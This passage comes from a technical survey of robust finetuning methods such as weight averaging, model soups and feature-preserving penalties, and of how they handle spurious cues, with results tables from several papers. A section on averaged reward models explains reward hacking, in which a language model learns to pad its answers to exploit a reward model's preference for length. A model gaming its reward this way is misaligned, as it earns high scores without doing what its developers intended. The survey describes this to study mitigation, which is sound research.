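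Their analysis treats each run as a random draw from the models that the training procedure could produce. For M runs and squared error, the expected error of the averaged model on the test data is

E[ bias² + (1/M)·var + ((M − 1)/M)·cov ] + O(Δ̄²).

The four terms have the following meanings:

- Bias is y − f̄(x), the gap between the correct answer y and f̄(x), the mean prediction over all possible runs.
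- Variance is the expected squared distance between one run's prediction and f̄(x).
- Covariance measures how far two runs deviate from f̄(x) in the same direction on the same input.
- Locality, Δ̄², is the expected squared distance between the averaged weights and the member furthest from them. If it is small, the averaged model predicts nearly the same as an ensemble, whose error the other three terms describe exactly.

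Averaging M predictions can reduce the variance but not the bias, because the mean has the same expected value, f̄(x), as a single prediction. The variance of the mean is (1/M²)·[M·var + M(M − 1)·cov], which simplifies to the two middle terms of the formula. If the runs deviate independently, the covariance is zero and only var/M remains. Averaging gains nothing if all the runs make the same predictions, because the covariance then equals the variance.

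Suppose that two tasks give a single model the same expected error of 0.25, but with different causes:

| Source of the error | Bias² | Variance | Covariance | One model | Average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared by all runs | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.193 |
| Mostly different in each run | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.098 |

Averaging removes 61% of the error where the runs disagree, but only 23% where they share the error. More runs would barely help in either case, because the error cannot fall below the sum of squared bias and covariance, which is 0.19 in one case and 0.09 in the other.

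The covariance is the easiest term for a developer to influence, and Ramé and colleagues tried to lower it by making the runs more diverse. On OfficeHome, a dataset of pictures of household objects in four styles, an average of models from separate runs gradually overtook an average of checkpoints from one run as the number of models grew. But diversity conflicts with locality, and the average could be less accurate than its members when the hyperparameters varied too widely or the runs started from different heads.

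Research on merging language models has since found similar limits. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) found that the benefit of adding models levelled off, and that merging two models from different fields gave better results on physics questions than merging two from the same field. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) applied the DiWA decomposition to language models of three sizes. Longer finetuning lowered the individual models' bias but raised their variance, and past a certain point plain averaging gave worse results. Merging methods that discard small or conflicting weight values handled this variance better. Neither paper separates errors caused by a spurious cue from other errors.

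### Which term grows under which shift

Ramé and colleagues argue that variance dominates under diversity shift, where the test inputs are of a new kind, and that bias dominates under correlation shift, where the relation between inputs and labels changes. Averaging should therefore help under diversity shift and fail under correlation shift.

For variance, they assume a very wide network, which behaves like a linear model built on a fixed measure of similarity between images. They also assume that the training images have equal norm and are hardly similar to one another. The expected variance on the test images is then approximately

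(n/2λ)·MMD² + a term that depends only on the test images,

where n is the number of training images, λ is the similarity of a training image to itself, and MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two collections of inputs. The further the test images lie from the training images, the less the training data constrain the predictions and the more the runs disagree.

To analyze bias, they assume that the mean model is nearly right on every input that could occur in the training data. The squared bias on the test data then has two main parts. The first adds up (f_T − f_S)² over the inputs that can occur in both training and testing, where f_S and f_T give the correct answers in training and testing. The second is the mean model's error on test inputs that could not have occurred in training.

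These results show which terms grow under a shift but not which one is largest. New inputs can raise the bias as well as the variance. If every finetuned model misclassifies a dog at night as a cat, averaging them will not correct the error. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this part of the bias and suggest that a well-pretrained encoder can reduce it.

The definition of correlation shift also fits Waterbirds poorly. It requires the correct answer for the same image to change between training and testing, but a duck in a forest is a waterbird in both. The term (f_T − f_S)² is therefore zero on Waterbirds, and by these definitions only the inputs shift. If the assumption about the mean model held, that model would be nearly right about ducks in forests, since some occur in training. But Sagawa and colleagues' finetuned network had 60% accuracy on its worst group, which suggests that the assumption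 fails for rare combinations.

Whether averaging helps against an imperfect cue depends on whether different runs misclassify the same birds, which the propositions don't settle. If one run misclassifies some of the ducks in forests and another run misclassifies others, the errors are variance and averaging can remove many of them. If the background causes all runs to misclassify the same ducks, the errors are bias. All runs are trained on data with the same 95% correlation, which makes shared errors likely, but only an experiment can measure how many there are.

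### DomainBed and ColoredMNIST

The evidence for the helpful case comes from DomainBed, a benchmark with five collections that each contain real images from several sources. A model trains on all but one of a collection's sources and is tested on the one left out. Ramé and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found diversity shift dominates in all five collections. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, with either a random or a probed head.

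| Method | Average accuracy, random head | Average accuracy, probed head |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| Average of checkpoints from one run | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 67.1% | 68.0% |

Averaging 20 runs gained about two points with either kind of head. Combining LP-FT with weight averaging also worked better than using either alone. A probed head keeps the finetuned weights closer to one another, which makes the locality term smaller.

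The evidence that averaging can fail comes from ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label. The colour agrees with the label in 90% of the images from one of its three sources, 80% in another and 10% in the third. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can reach about 75% accuracy. Because colour follows these noisy labels, the most likely label for a given coloured digit changes between sources, as the definition of correlation shift requires.

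The column headings below give the agreement between colour and label in the source left out for testing. For the results in the last column, the researchers could use test images to choose among models.

| Method | 90% | 80% | 10% | 10%, chosen on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 71.5% | 73.3% | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 71.0% | 72.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| DiWA, all 20 runs | 69.1% | 72.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
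| DiWA, greedy selection | 71.3% | 72.9% | 10.0% | 21.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 72.5% | 73.3% | 10.2% | 58.5% |

Only the test on the 10% source measures reliance on a cue that was useful in training. For that test, the models train on the 90% and 80% sources, where colour predicts the label correctly about 85% of the time, more often than shape does. A model that follows colour alone scores 10% on the test, and all the methods scored close to that. The average of 20 models that follow colour also followed colour, as the bias term implies.

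When the 90% source is the test set, colour agrees with the label in only about 45% of the examples from the other two sources combined, so it is of little use in training. The uniform average scored lower there than a single model (69.1% against 71.5%), but the cue therefore has little to do with the drop. The ensemble of the same runs scored 71.0%, which suggests that the locality term is responsible. Ramé and colleagues used a small network designed for digits here instead of the pretrained one, and weights from such runs may be harder to average.

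Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that work with the same head in every training source, did far better when test images were used to choose the model. A model can therefore avoid the colour cue, but the method requires knowing which source each training image came from, and choosing the model required labelled images in which the cue is misleading. The uniform average has the same figures under both ways of choosing, so its 10.6% is not strictly comparable with the 21.5% for a single model chosen again using test images.

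ColoredMNIST is an extreme case, because its cue predicts the training labels better than the core feature does and the network has no pretrained features to preserve. It confirms that averaging does not remove an error that all runs share, but it does not show how often runs share errors when a pretrained model could learn the core feature.

### Averaging models that use different cues

Averaging could do more if some of the models relied on the cue and others did not, but the loss would have to stay low along a straight path between the two kinds of model. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tested whether such paths exist in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave the loss of both unaffected. A model that recognises birds by shape and one that recognises them by scenery are not mechanistically similar, because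 new scenery raises the loss of only the second.

The researchers added a box of 3 × 3 pixels to CIFAR-10 photographs, in a position that depended on the class. Networks trained with the box relied on it, and their accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers placed the box at random, while networks trained without it were unaffected. A curved path of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but a straight one did not, even after the researchers reordered the neurons of one network to match the other.

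That result alone is weak evidence about soups, since separately trained networks can lack a straight low-loss path between them for other reasons. In a more relevant experiment, Lubana and colleagues took networks trained with the box and finetuned them on photographs without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the finetuned network usually stayed connected to the original by a straight low-loss path and kept following the box whenever it was present. With a large learning rate, a barrier of high loss appeared on the path and the network stopped following the box. When the box had been a perfect cue in the original training, the barrier and the change in behaviour appeared together even at small learning rates.

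The researchers then compared methods for removing the cue using only 2,500 photographs without boxes. In the version below, 60% of the original training images had a box. The last column counts answers that match the box after they replaced the photograph, so lower is better.

| Method | No box | Box in the usual place | Box in a random place | New photograph, same box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
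| LP-FT | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| Connectivity-based finetuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

Models trained with ordinary finetuning or LP-FT classified clean photographs fairly well but still followed the box when it was present. The researchers' own method, connectivity-based finetuning, adds two loss terms. One creates a barrier on the straight line between the finetuned network and the original, and the other pulls together the average features of each class with and without the box. This removed nearly all reliance on the box, but the method needs data known to be free of it.

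Soups need models that are linearly connected, meaning that there is no loss barrier on the straight line between their weights. If such models also tend to use the same cues, few models in a soup will rely on different ones. But Lubana and colleagues conjecture only that models that are not linearly connected must use different mechanisms. They do not claim the reverse, and they note that models with different mechanisms can be linearly connected if the mechanisms are about equally complex.

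In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) show that averaging models with different sensitivities can be useful in practice. They trained a network to withstand one kind of deliberate image perturbation, then briefly finetuned copies of it against other kinds. Changing the proportions of two copies in the average smoothly traded one kind of robustness for the other.

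An average of a biased and an unbiased model may therefore be worse than either, even on ordinary data, if a barrier lies between them. If there is no barrier, the average is likely to use both properties. In the earlier two-feature example, the correct head was (1, 0) and a head that used only the background would be (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which dilutes the core feature as much as the background cue and so produces a tie for a waterbird on land.

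The greedy recipe would not fix this, because its validation images contain the cue too. If the biased model scores higher on them, it enters the soup first, and the unbiased model is left out if adding it lowers validation accuracy. Validating on images from the new setting could reverse that choice. Croce and colleagues used a limited number of images from each ImageNet variant to choose each model's share of the average, and the best mixture differed between variants.

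### Averaged reward models

The same questions arise for reward models, which developers use to train language models. A reward model is usually a language model finetuned on pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one, so that it learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Reinforcement learning then updates the main language model so that its answers score higher.

A reward model can pick up surface cues from the comparisons it is trained on. If people often preferred the longer of two answers because it was more complete, length predicts their choice, and the reward model may score padding highly. The language model then learns to pad its answers. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the developers wanted. A spurious cue can do more harm here than in image classification, because training pushes the language model toward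 answers that exploit it.

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) applied weight averaging to this problem. They finetuned several reward models from the same pretrained model and averaged their weights into a single model, which scored the answers during reinforcement learning. As with soups, the shared pretraining keeps the models linearly connected, and the averaged model takes less compute to run than an ensemble.

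*WARM* targets two problems. The language model's answers change as it learns, so the reward model must score kinds of text that were not in its training data, and the human preferences are inconsistent. The DiWA analysis gives a reason to expect averaging to help with both. Reward models from different runs may score unfamiliar answers differently and memorise different mistaken labels, and averaging reduces such differences. Averaging would not remove a preference for length that runs through the whole dataset, because that preference would bias every reward model in the same direction.

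Ensembles of reward models, which average scores instead of weights, have the same weakness in principle. They "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* (2023). WARM's developers reported that their method worked for summarisation but acknowledged, in a passage quoted by the journalist Roger Montti, that it does not fully remove "spurious correlations or biases inherent in the preference data".

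## Penalising movement away from pretrained weights or features

Weight averaging corrects a model after finetuning, while a penalty restrains it during finetuning, through a term added to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ · (distance from the pretrained model).

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary finetuning, while a very large λ keeps the features nearly fixed so that only the head learns, as in linear probing. The methods differ mainly in what they measure the distance between, such as weights, features or predictions.

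### Distance in weights

Developers commonly train networks with weight decay, a penalty of (α/2)‖w‖² that pulls every weight towards zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argued that zero is the wrong target for finetuning, because training starts from pretrained weights that are worth keeping. Their penalty, L2-SP (SP for "starting point"), pulls towards those weights instead:

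(α/2)‖w_S − w_S⁰‖² + (β/2)‖w_new‖².

Here w_S stands for the weights of the layers taken from the pretrained network, w_S⁰ for their pretrained values, and w_new for the weights of the new head. The head has no pretrained values, so its weights still decay towards zero.

Li and colleagues finetuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, or on the scene photographs in Places 365 for indoor scenes. To measure forgetting, they reattached the original head to the finetuned network and tested it on the original task.

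| New task | Training images per class | Accuracy: weight decay / L2-SP | Points lost on the original task: weight decay / L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 80 | 79.6% / 84.2% | 24.1 / 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 100 | 81.4% / 85.1% | 14.1 / 4.7 |
| Caltech 256 (objects) | 30 | 81.5% / 83.5% | 15.4 / 4.2 |
| Caltech 256 (objects) | 60 | 85.3% / 86.4% | 16.9 / 3.6 |

L2-SP was more accurate on every new task and forgot much less of the old one. On Caltech 256, doubling the training images cut its lead from 2.0 to 1.1 points, so the pretrained weights were more useful when data were scarce. Another version penalised changes more heavily for the weights that mattered most to the original task. It forgot slightly less but was no more accurate on the new tasks.

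The advantage of penalising movement away from pretrained weights depends on how well those weights suit the new task. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) tested L2-SP on datasets chosen for being unlike ImageNet and found it less accurate than ordinary weight decay, in line with two earlier papers.

### A one-weight illustration

A model with a single weight shows what such a penalty does to a spurious cue. Let d be the value that the training data favour and p the pretrained value. Minimising

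(w − d)² + λ(w − p)²

gives w = (d + λp)/(1 + λ), a weighted average of the two. The numbers below are invented, with λ = 1. One row applies the formula to a weight on a cue and the other to a weight on a core feature.

| Weight on | Value the data favour, d | Pretrained value, p | Value with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Core feature | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |

The penalty limits changes to both the cue weight and the core weight. For a duck in a forest, where the background counts against the right answer, the score is the core weight minus the cue weight, which is 0.2 without the penalty and 0.25 with it. This small gain exists only because the pretrained model already gave the core feature more weight than the cue. Swapping the pretrained values changes the penalised weights to 0.60 for the cue and 0.55 for the core feature. The score is then −0.05, so the model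 misclassifies the duck, which it would have classified correctly without the penalty.

In a new head, L2-SP pulls both weights towards zero instead of towards pretrained values. The weights shrink to 0.40 and 0.50, but the cue keeps the same share as without a penalty.

Treating the weights separately ignores that a larger weight on a cue reduces the weight needed on a core feature that predicts the same labels. Li and colleagues derive a more general formula that accounts for this, using a quadratic approximation of the loss. Along each principal direction of the loss surface, the solution is again an average of the data's optimum and the pretrained weights, in proportions h/(h + α) and α/(h + α), where h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The solution therefore stays closest to the pretrained weights in the directions where the loss is flattest.

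This is a problem when the cue is imperfect. Suppose a core feature always gives the label and a cue agrees with it 95% of the time, both coded as +1 or −1. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the curvature is 1.9 in the direction where both weights rise together, but only 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. With α = 1, the data have a 66% share in determining the sum of the weights and a 9% share in determining their difference.

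That difference is the model's score on images where the cue misleads. Training without the penalty would bring it to 1, with no weight on the cue. If the pretrained weights are 0.4 on the core feature and 0.1 on the cue, training with the penalty only raises the difference from 0.3 to 0.36. If the pretrained weights are swapped, the difference ends at −0.18 and the model misclassifies these images. In this linear model, the penalty mostly cancels what the model could have learned from the few exceptions in the training data. A deep network may lose less, since it often only memorises such exceptions even without the penalty.

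### Distance in features

Two networks can have very different weights and still compute nearly the same thing. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, therefore penalised distance in features. Their method, LDIFS, minimises

classification loss + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ_θ(xᵢ) − Φ_θ₀(xᵢ)‖²,

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, θ for the current ones, and the sum runs over the N finetuning images. Φ joins the internal representations from five points in the network into one long vector, after scaling each to the same length. For the CLIP model in the main experiments, this vector has 192,000 entries. The penalty needs no images from pretraining or from any other task.

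To test what a finetuned model could no longer recognise, Mukhoti and colleagues finetuned CLIP on one dataset, froze its image encoder, and trained a linear probe on each of several other datasets. They measured forgetting as the change in the probe's accuracy compared with a probe on the original CLIP. They preferred this to zero-shot accuracy because finetuning can misalign image features with the text encoder while leaving the classes easy to separate.

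The table gives these changes in percentage points after finetuning on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset. Ordinary finetuning started from the zero-shot head, while the other three methods started from a probed head.

| Tested on | Ordinary finetuning | LP-FT | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −9.78 | −6.03 | −0.56 | +1.06 |
| Traffic signs | −8.39 | −4.35 | −1.20 | +1.98 |
| Car models | −7.85 | −6.27 | −1.84 | +0.53 |
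| Textures | −5.85 | −1.81 | +0.05 | +2.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | −5.32 | −4.24 | −0.60 | +0.34 |
| House numbers | −5.12 | −4.45 | −2.51 | +3.03 |
| Other aerial images | −2.16 | −1.40 | +0.05 | +0.79 |
| Handwritten digits | −1.32 | −1.48 | −0.20 | +0.13 |
| Average change | −5.72 | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| Accuracy on EuroSAT itself | 98.76% | 98.87% | 98.20% | 98.22% |

Ordinary finetuning did the most damage to features for everyday objects, cars and traffic signs, and much less to those for other aerial images. LDIFS caused no damage that the test could detect. It slightly improved results on all eight other datasets but scored half a point lower on EuroSAT.

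The pattern was similar when Mukhoti and colleagues finetuned on each of ten datasets in turn. LDIFS with a probed head had the best average change in eight of the ten cases, and its average change was positive in eight. The worst forgetting came from finetuning on house numbers, where ordinary finetuning lost 11.1 points on average and LDIFS lost 0.3. L2-SP also preserved a lot, but it sometimes did worse on the new task. On traffic signs it reached 95.0%, compared with 97.8% for LDIFS and 98.5% for ordinary finetuning.

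When the penalty applied only to changes in the last layer's features, the earlier layers still drifted and the model forgot considerably more.

These experiments show that a penalty can preserve pretrained features almost completely, which is necessary if preserving them is to reduce reliance on a spurious cue. They do not show that it does, because LDIFS also preserves the features that describe scenery and puts no penalty on the head. Mukhoti and colleagues warn that the finetuned model can inherit any biases of the pretrained one.

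### Context, outputs and the pretraining loss

*Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) aims more narrowly to preserve CLIP's ability to recognise context through captions. Context here means everything in an image other than the object to be classified, such as its background, style or viewpoint. In one test, CLIP told art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches apart with 82.5% accuracy. After finetuning on object labels, its accuracy fell to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

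Their method, CAR-FT, tries to keep this ability. It takes caption templates such as "a sketch of a …", averages the text features of each template over all class names, and compares an image with the results. A softmax turns the similarities into a probability for each context. The loss is

classification loss + α · KL[ p(context | x; θ₀) ‖ p(context | x; θ) ],

with α = 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. The features may change freely as long as the model reads the same context from the image as before.

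CAR-FT reached 83.3% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 56.9% over five shifted test sets, compared with 81.7% and 54.0% for LP-FT, and 81.2% and 48.7% for finetuning from a zero-shot head. One of the five sets, ObjectNet, shows objects against unusual backgrounds, rotated or from odd viewpoints. CAR-FT scored 32.6% there, zero-shot CLIP 29.8%, LP-FT 28.2% and finetuning from the zero-shot head 27.4%. Of these test sets, ObjectNet comes closest to testing reliance on backgrounds, and finetuning with the penalty scored highest on it. But ObjectNet changes background, rotation and viewpoint together, so the gain cannot be attributed to reduced reliance on backgrounds alone.

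CAR-FT is based on the idea that a model aware of context can correct for it, but such a model can also use context as evidence for the label. On Waterbirds, CAR-FT with suitable templates would preserve the distinction between water and land, which is the spurious cue.

*Finetune like you pretrain*, whose method is known as FLYP, uses no penalty at all. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) keeps CLIP's pretraining loss and changes only the data. It turns each class label into a caption and continues to train both encoders on the resulting pairs. For N images Iᵢ with captions Tᵢ, image encoder f and text encoder g, the loss is

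−(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(f(Iᵢ)·g(Tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(f(Iᵢ)·g(Tⱼ)) ) + log( exp(f(Iᵢ)·g(Tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(f(Iⱼ)·g(Tᵢ)) ) ].

FLYP keeps the pretraining objective but doesn't limit how far the model moves, and the model does move far. In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, FLYP lost 6.7 points on other datasets after finetuning on EuroSAT and 8.5 after finetuning on traffic signs, compared with 5.7 and 5.9 for ordinary finetuning. "Finetune Like You Pretrain" reports that FLYP nevertheless consistently outperformed methods designed for finetuning image-text models, and leaves the reason as an open question. Good preservation of the original features seems unlikely to be the reason.

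*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim et al., 2023) introduces CaRot, which adds two terms to the same contrastive loss. The first is λ‖WᵀW − I‖², where W is the last projection matrix of the image encoder and I is the identity matrix. It pushes the columns of W to be perpendicular, so that the features carry less redundant information. The second is self-distillation, which trains the model to match the image-caption similarities predicted by a teacher whose weights are a running average of the model's own weights during training. CaRot therefore slows changes in the model's outputs without tying them permanently to those of the pretrained model.

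Oh and colleagues motivate the design with an upper bound on the error under distribution shift. Apart from terms that finetuning cannot control, the bound is the calibration error on the training distribution plus d/σ_min, where d is the number of features and σ_min is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix after each feature is scaled to a variance of 1. The theorem assumes that the shift changes the relations between features but not the distribution of any single feature, which fits the case of a reversed cue quite well.

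However, the bound doesn't guarantee anything. The singular values of such a matrix average 1, so σ_min is at most 1 and d/σ_min is at least d, whereas the error being bounded cannot exceed 1. A strong cue makes the bound even looser. For two features that agree in 95% of cases, σ_min is 0.1 and the term equals 20. The evidence for CaRot must therefore come from its experiments on the ImageNet variants, ObjectNet and artificially corrupted images.

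### Penalties on interpretable directions

LDIFS treats every change in the features as equally undesirable. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish between changes by what they mean. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a feature vector r as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to things people can name, such as "ladder" or "red paint". The encoder computes s = TopK(W_e r), which sets all but the K largest activations to zero, and the decoder reconstructs r as W_d s. For the main CLIP model, r has 512 entries, the dictionary has 2,048 directions and K is 16.

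The method, SAE-FT, trains this autoencoder once on the features of the pretrained model and then freezes it. Let Δr be the change that finetuning makes to an image's features and Δs the change in its dictionary activations. The loss is

classification loss + λ₁‖Δr − W_d Δs‖² + λ₂ · (1/p) Σₖ (1 − mₖ)|sₖ|,

where p is the size of the dictionary, sₖ is the current activation of direction k, and mₖ is 1 if that direction was active for the same image before finetuning and 0 otherwise. The first penalty discourages changes that the dictionary cannot express, and the second discourages directions that are new to the image. Because K directions are always active, keeping new ones out also keeps the old ones in. The model can still make the existing directions stronger or weaker at no cost.

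Morelli and colleagues give the example of a pirate ship that the zero-shot model misclassified as a schooner. SAE-FT raised the activation of the "pirate ship" direction above that of the "schooner" direction, and both remained active. The autoencoder adds about 5% to the computation for ten epochs on ImageNet and is not needed after finetuning.

The researchers also used the autoencoder to compare models finetuned on ImageNet. Overlap is the average share of an image's active directions that are the same before and after finetuning. CKA measures how similar two sets of features are, ignoring rotation and overall scale.

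| Model | Similarity to zero-shot features (CKA) | Overlap of active directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Plain penalty on the last features | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.78 |

WiSE-FT averages the weights of the finetuned and zero-shot models. The plain penalty is λ‖Δr‖², a simplified LDIFS applied only to the final features.

Morelli and colleagues probably overstate the damage when they read the overlap of 0.19 as the loss of about 80% of the model's concepts. The autoencoder detects each concept only in its original direction, so a concept that has moved to another direction counts as lost. For the ordinarily finetuned model, the dictionary also reconstructed the features worse than a constant guess would. Linear probes, which can detect information in any direction, suggest a milder loss. When Mukhoti and colleagues finetuned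 the same kind of CLIP model on ImageNet in the ordinary way, probes on five other datasets lost 2.9 points on average. Still, the low CKA confirms that the features changed by more than a rotation.

The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet and the average over its four usual variants.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
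| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| CAR-FT | 81.9% | 62.5% |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 63.7% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Plain penalty on the last features | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

SAE-FT has the highest average under distribution shift, but its lead over the plain penalty is a tenth of a point, no more than the standard deviation across its training runs. Morelli and colleagues call the gain marginal and see the main benefit as the ability to inspect and control what changes. Simply keeping the features close to their pretrained values accounts for nearly all of the 5.5-point improvement over ordinary finetuning.

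Small differences elsewhere in the table deserve similar caution, because Morelli and colleagues took most of the figures for rival methods from other papers. Mao and colleagues reported 83.3% on ImageNet for CAR-FT with the same CLIP model, where the table has 81.9%. In their own run, finetuning from a zero-shot head averaged 54.0% on the four variants, about five points below the ordinary finetuning in the table. The training recipe evidently affects accuracy more than the choice among the best few methods does.

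SAE-FT had a clearer advantage where the pretrained model was weak. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, zero-shot CLIP had an F1 score of 11.0 on the shifted test set. F1 combines how many animals of a species the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species. Ordinary finetuning reached 35.6, the plain penalty 34.7 and SAE-FT 38.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6. A penalty that holds all features in place helps little when the task needs different ones, as the 2021 experiments with L2-SP also showed. Letting the model reweight its features seems to ease the problem.

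The method is sensitive to the autoencoder's settings. Doubling K to 32 without retuning the penalty lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 72.0% on ImageNet-R and from 52.6% to 46.3% on ImageNet-A.

Morelli and colleagues say that SAE-FT can penalise "the emergence of spurious features". The formula penalises a spurious feature only if the pretrained model did not already detect it in the image. A photograph of a duck on a lake probably activates a direction for water before finetuning, so mₖ is 1 and the model can strengthen that direction without penalty. A cue that CLIP represents poorly, such as an artificial mark, would be harder to adopt. SAE-FT should therefore help more against unfamiliar cues than against scenery, although nobody has tested this prediction. A developer could at least use the dictionary to check afterwards whether finetuning had strengthened the directions for water.

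### The pretrained model, the finetuning set and the penalty's strength

All these penalties assume that the pretrained model is worth staying close to. A larger pretraining dataset usually gives a more robust starting model, but finetuning may remove that robustness. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) introduced ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark that uses several ImageNet variants to measure how much robustness a model keeps after finetuning. When the finetuning dataset was small, models pretrained on the largest web collections, such as LAION-2B, could end up less robust than models pretrained on smaller, curated datasets. A developer with little data therefore cannot rely on a large pretraining dataset to keep the finetuned model robust, and has the most to gain if a penalty works.

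None of the results for these methods measures reliance on a known cue. Li, Mukhoti, Morelli and their colleagues did not test for it, and the figures for CAR-FT, CaRot, FLYP and ImageNet-RIB come from benchmarks without labelled cues. Morelli and colleagues report worst-group accuracy on the satellite images of FMoW, but the groups are regions of the world, not combinations of a label and a cue. SAE-FT and the plain penalty both reached 42.8% in the worst region, compared with 40.2% for ordinary finetuning, but this gain could come from features that work better on unfamiliar landscapes.

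Choosing λ raises the same difficulty as choosing how long to probe. Mukhoti and colleagues chose it by accuracy on held-out images from the finetuning task. If such images contain the cue, choosing λ this way will tend to rule out a penalty strong enough to suppress it. A mild form of this conflict appears even without a known cue. When Morelli and colleagues raised the overall strength of their penalty from 50 to 90, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 83.2% to 82.5% while the average over the variants rose from 64.3% to 64.7%, so the setting with the best ImageNet accuracy had the worst average on the variants.

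## Tests with a known cue in tinted ImageNet and CelebA

The ImageNet variants have no labelled cues, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) added one by tinting ImageNet photographs in colours that depended on the class. Their broader aim was to find out which failures pretraining can prevent, so they compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch. They finetuned in three ways, including LP-FT, so the experiments also test whether a better starting head makes a model rely less on the cue.

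### What the starting weights can change

Their analysis uses logistic regression, which has one layer of weights. Each input x is a list of d numbers, its label y is +1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of wᵀx. Gradient descent starts from weights w_init and minimises

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y·wᵀx)).

Pretraining enters only through w_init. Let W be the span of the training inputs and W⊥ the directions orthogonal to all of them. Theorem 4.1 states that, with a suitable learning rate, the weights converge to

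ŵ = w* + proj_W⊥(w_init).

The first term, w*, lies in W and depends only on the training data. The second is the part of the starting weights outside the span. The theorem assumes that the training inputs do not span the whole space and that the loss has a minimum.

The proof has two steps. As in the analysis of feature distortion, training never moves the weights in a direction orthogonal to the training inputs, so the part of w_init in W⊥ does not change. Inside W, the loss is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point, and gradient descent reaches that point from any start.

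Suppose that a bird classifier uses three numbers. The bill is +1 if it looks like a waterbird's and −1 otherwise, and it matches the label in 80% of the training images. The background is coded in the same way and matches in 90%. The third number responds to a bird's outline in the dark and is zero in every training image, because all of them show daytime scenes. If the bill and the background err independently, 100 training images divide as follows:

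| | Background matches the label | Background misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Bill matches the label | 72 | 8 |
| Bill misleads | 18 | 2 |

The loss on these data is lowest when the bill has a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and the background has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The next table compares a model trained from scratch with a pretrained model that starts with a weight of 2 on the bill and 0 on the background.

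| Start | Starting weights (bill, background, outline) | Weights after training | Score for a duck in a forest (1, −1, 0) | Score for a duck at night (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | (0, 0, 0) | (1.39, 2.20, 0) | −0.81 | 0 |
| Pretrained | (2, 0, 1) | (1.39, 2.20, 1) | −0.81 | 1 |

A positive score means "waterbird". Pretraining helps with the duck at night, where the model trained from scratch does no better than chance. It doesn't help with the duck in the forest, even though the pretrained model classified that duck correctly before finetuning. The training data alone determine the final weight on the background, so its pretrained value of zero has no effect.

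The result changes if the background is wrong only when the bill is also wrong. Suppose the two agree in every training image and match the label 80% of the time. Training then determines only the sum of their weights, which is 1.39. The difference between the weights keeps its starting value because it lies outside the span of the training inputs. Training from scratch ends at (0.69, 0.69), which gives a tie for the duck in the forest. The pretrained model ends at (1.69, −0.31) and classifies the duck correctly. The starting weights decide the outcome here because the bill and background always agree in training. If they sometimes disagreed, finetuning would override what the model learned in pretraining. In a model with a separate head, this protection would require a head that also comes from pretraining, such as CLIP's zero-shot head. A probed head learns from the same training images,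 so it produces the same tie.

### Four altered versions of ImageNet

Real networks have many layers, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether the same pattern holds in practice. They built two in-support and two out-of-support shifts from ImageNet:

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
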